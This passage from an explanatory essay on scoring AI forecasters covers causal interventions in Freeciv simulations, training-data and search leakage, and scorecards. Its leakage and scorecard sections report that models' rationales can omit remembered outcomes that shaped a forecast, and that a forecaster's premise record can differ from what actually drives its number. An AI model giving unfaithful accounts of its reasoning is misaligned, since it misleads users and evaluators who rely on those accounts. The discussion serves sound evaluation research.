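None of these methods scores a causal forecast, which here is the probability of a rate cut if an outside intervention brought inflation below 3%. Even a thousand real meetings would mostly test the conditional probabilities of 80% and 25%, because weak spending would still affect both inflation and the bank. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by using a simulation, as the FOCUS tournament did with human forecasters.

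*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. The forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and predicts what will have happened by later turns, up to turn 270. To score a causal forecast, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, and let the game continue. The two changes they have tried are switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury.

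For each intervention, the study compared a model's original forecast with the one it made after learning of the change, scoring both against the changed game. All nine models in the main comparison improved on average, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic intervention and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold intervention. Some of the improvement for gold may require little causal reasoning, since a model asked about the size of the treasury can add 500 to its original forecast.

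In a placebo test, Claude Opus 4.5 received a conditional question whose condition changed nothing about the game. Its Brier score was 0.165, close to its ordinary score of 0.169, so the "if" wording alone had little effect. When the condition was a real switch to a republic, its score was much worse, at 0.360, which seems odd given the gains.

The results could still be compatible. If Opus's original forecast would have scored 0.40 in the changed game, then 0.360 is an improvement. Opus 4.5 also wasn't one of the nine models with positive gains, so it may have adjusted its forecast badly in response to the news. Lee and colleagues reasonably take the test as evidence that the model responded to the content of the intervention, but the test doesn't show that the model responded correctly.

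A single replay is also a noisy test. Suppose a simulated bank cuts 70% of the time when someone forces inflation down. A causal forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average against single outcomes, and a forecast of 60% scores 0.22. If the researchers run the simulation many times and compare each forecast with the share of runs that end in a cut, the squared errors are 0 and 0.01. Lee and colleagues suggest this repeated-run comparison as a future extension.

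The interventions were presented as demonstrations, not as a fully powered benchmark. Freeciv is much simpler than the real world, and its computer-controlled players follow fixed rules, so skill in the game may not transfer. Across 30 models, scores on ordinary yes-or-no questions about Freeciv correlated at only 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's real-data questions.

Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) expanded the benchmark in a November version to 24 models, three simulations and nine tasks, including causal interventions. Scores had a correlation of 0.86 with general measures of ability. But *CivWorldBench* (2026), which also uses Freeciv, found that models' rankings on ordinary forecasts didn't consistently match their rankings on interventions, which is a good reason to report causal accuracy separately.

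### When the forecaster already knows the answer

If a model's training data includes the outcome of a past event, the scores for both its forecast and its premises can be unreliable. For example, a model trained on data that includes May's 3.2% inflation figure could give premise A a probability of 2% and score very well even if it is poor at forecasting inflation. Simulated futures avoid this problem because their outcomes can't be in the training data.

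In WorldReasoner, GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% of 120 questions correctly without search. Its accuracy fell to 52.7% when Chi and colleagues removed the 65 questions that had opened before its training data ended. Memorisation could explain the drop, but accuracy can also fall without it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their training, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. A model legitimately has more information about the period just before its training ended, and that information becomes outdated.

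Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate this effect from leakage. An outside reference, such as a similar model that never saw the outcomes, can separate the two. Zhang and Stadie also show that if a memory moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome, the Brier score falls by a fraction w(2 − w), so even faint memories matter. For example, if the bank holds, a 58% forecast made without any memory of the outcome scores 0.336. A vague memory that moves the forecast halfway to zero, to 29%, lowers the score to 0.084, which is three quarters of the improvement from moving it all the way.

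Telling a model to ignore later events only partly removes the advantage it gains from having seen them in training. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. This removed 48% of their advantage on questions whose answers they could have seen in training. When the models also had to reason step by step, about 98% of their reasoning contained no reference to later events, but an advantage remained. A rationale can therefore leave out later events even when the model's memory of them has influenced the forecast.

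Search is another source of leaks. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used Google's date filter to look for pages from before each of 393 forecasting questions opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the question opened, and for 41% a page gave away the answer. Some sites had updated old pages, and others showed new headlines beside an old article. On 93 questions where a page gave away the answer, a model scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages containing major leaks.

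Stricter filters help but let some leaks through. *OracleProto* (2026) found later facts in 137 of 10,000 search results that had passed its filter. If leaks were spread evenly, a forecaster shown fifty results would have about a 50% chance of seeing at least one.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* applies a similar check to the rationale. A program splits it into claims, finds when each became public, and reruns the model with different combinations of claims to measure how much each moves the forecast. With date-filtered search, leaked claims accounted for 13.1% of the total influence in Qwen3.5-35B's rationales. Rebuilding the forecasts from claims that passed the check cut this to 1.8%. But the method can't catch a memory that the model leaves out of the rationale, which is the case Li and colleagues warn about.

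The safest approach is to save the premise record before the event happens. Tests on past events should use questions that opened after the model's training ended and copies of web pages saved at the time. Liptay and colleagues used such copies but still had to exclude Claude Opus 4.7, because its training data ran past the outcomes and its forecasts showed signs of leakage.

### A scorecard with separate scores

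A scorecard should keep four properties apart. Here is one for June, comparing the inflation forecaster with a price copier that submitted the same 58% and the same premise record:

| Property | Test | Inflation forecaster | Price copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Brier score of the 58% | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| Premise accuracy | Brier score of premise A | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Premise accuracy | Brier score of the 25% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
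| Causal accuracy | Error of the causal 70% and 40% | No score | No score |
| Faithfulness | Gap between implied and actual forecast without the inflation article | 0 points | 16.5 points |

The last row comes from the earlier test that removed the inflation article. Without the article, the record implies 41.5%, but the price copier stays at 58%. No outcome could separate the two forecasters, because they had submitted identical numbers.

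Combining the rows into one total would let a good accuracy score hide an unfaithful record. Different users also need different rows. A shop that orders stock from daily forecasts needs only accuracy. The firm with a loan to refinance also needs the 25% to be right and the record to be faithful, because it plans to act on the inflation figure before the bank meets.

The finance minister who wants to push inflation down needs the score in the causal row, which is empty because nobody intervened in June. The row should stay empty until there is a randomised trial or a simulation that resembles the bank closely enough, and the scores for the conditional forecasts can't substitute for a causal score.
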